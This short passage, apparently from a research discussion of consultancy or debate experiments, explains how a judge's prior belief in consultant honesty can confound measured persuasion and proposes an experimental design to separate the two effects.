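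Both studies measure judges' performance, but neither fits a mixture model to it, so each judge's initial trust in the consultant's honesty is unknown. Suppose a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.4 before the consultant defends it. If he thinks half of consultants are honest, he should stay at 0.4 until he hears a good argument. If he thinks 80% are, the consultant's choice of answer alone raises his belief to 0.73. He then changes sides even if the arguments are worthless, and experimenters can't tell from his final answer whether his initial trust or the arguments changed his mind. They could separate the two causes by telling some judges that half of consultants are honest and others that 80% are, then giving both groups the same arguments.
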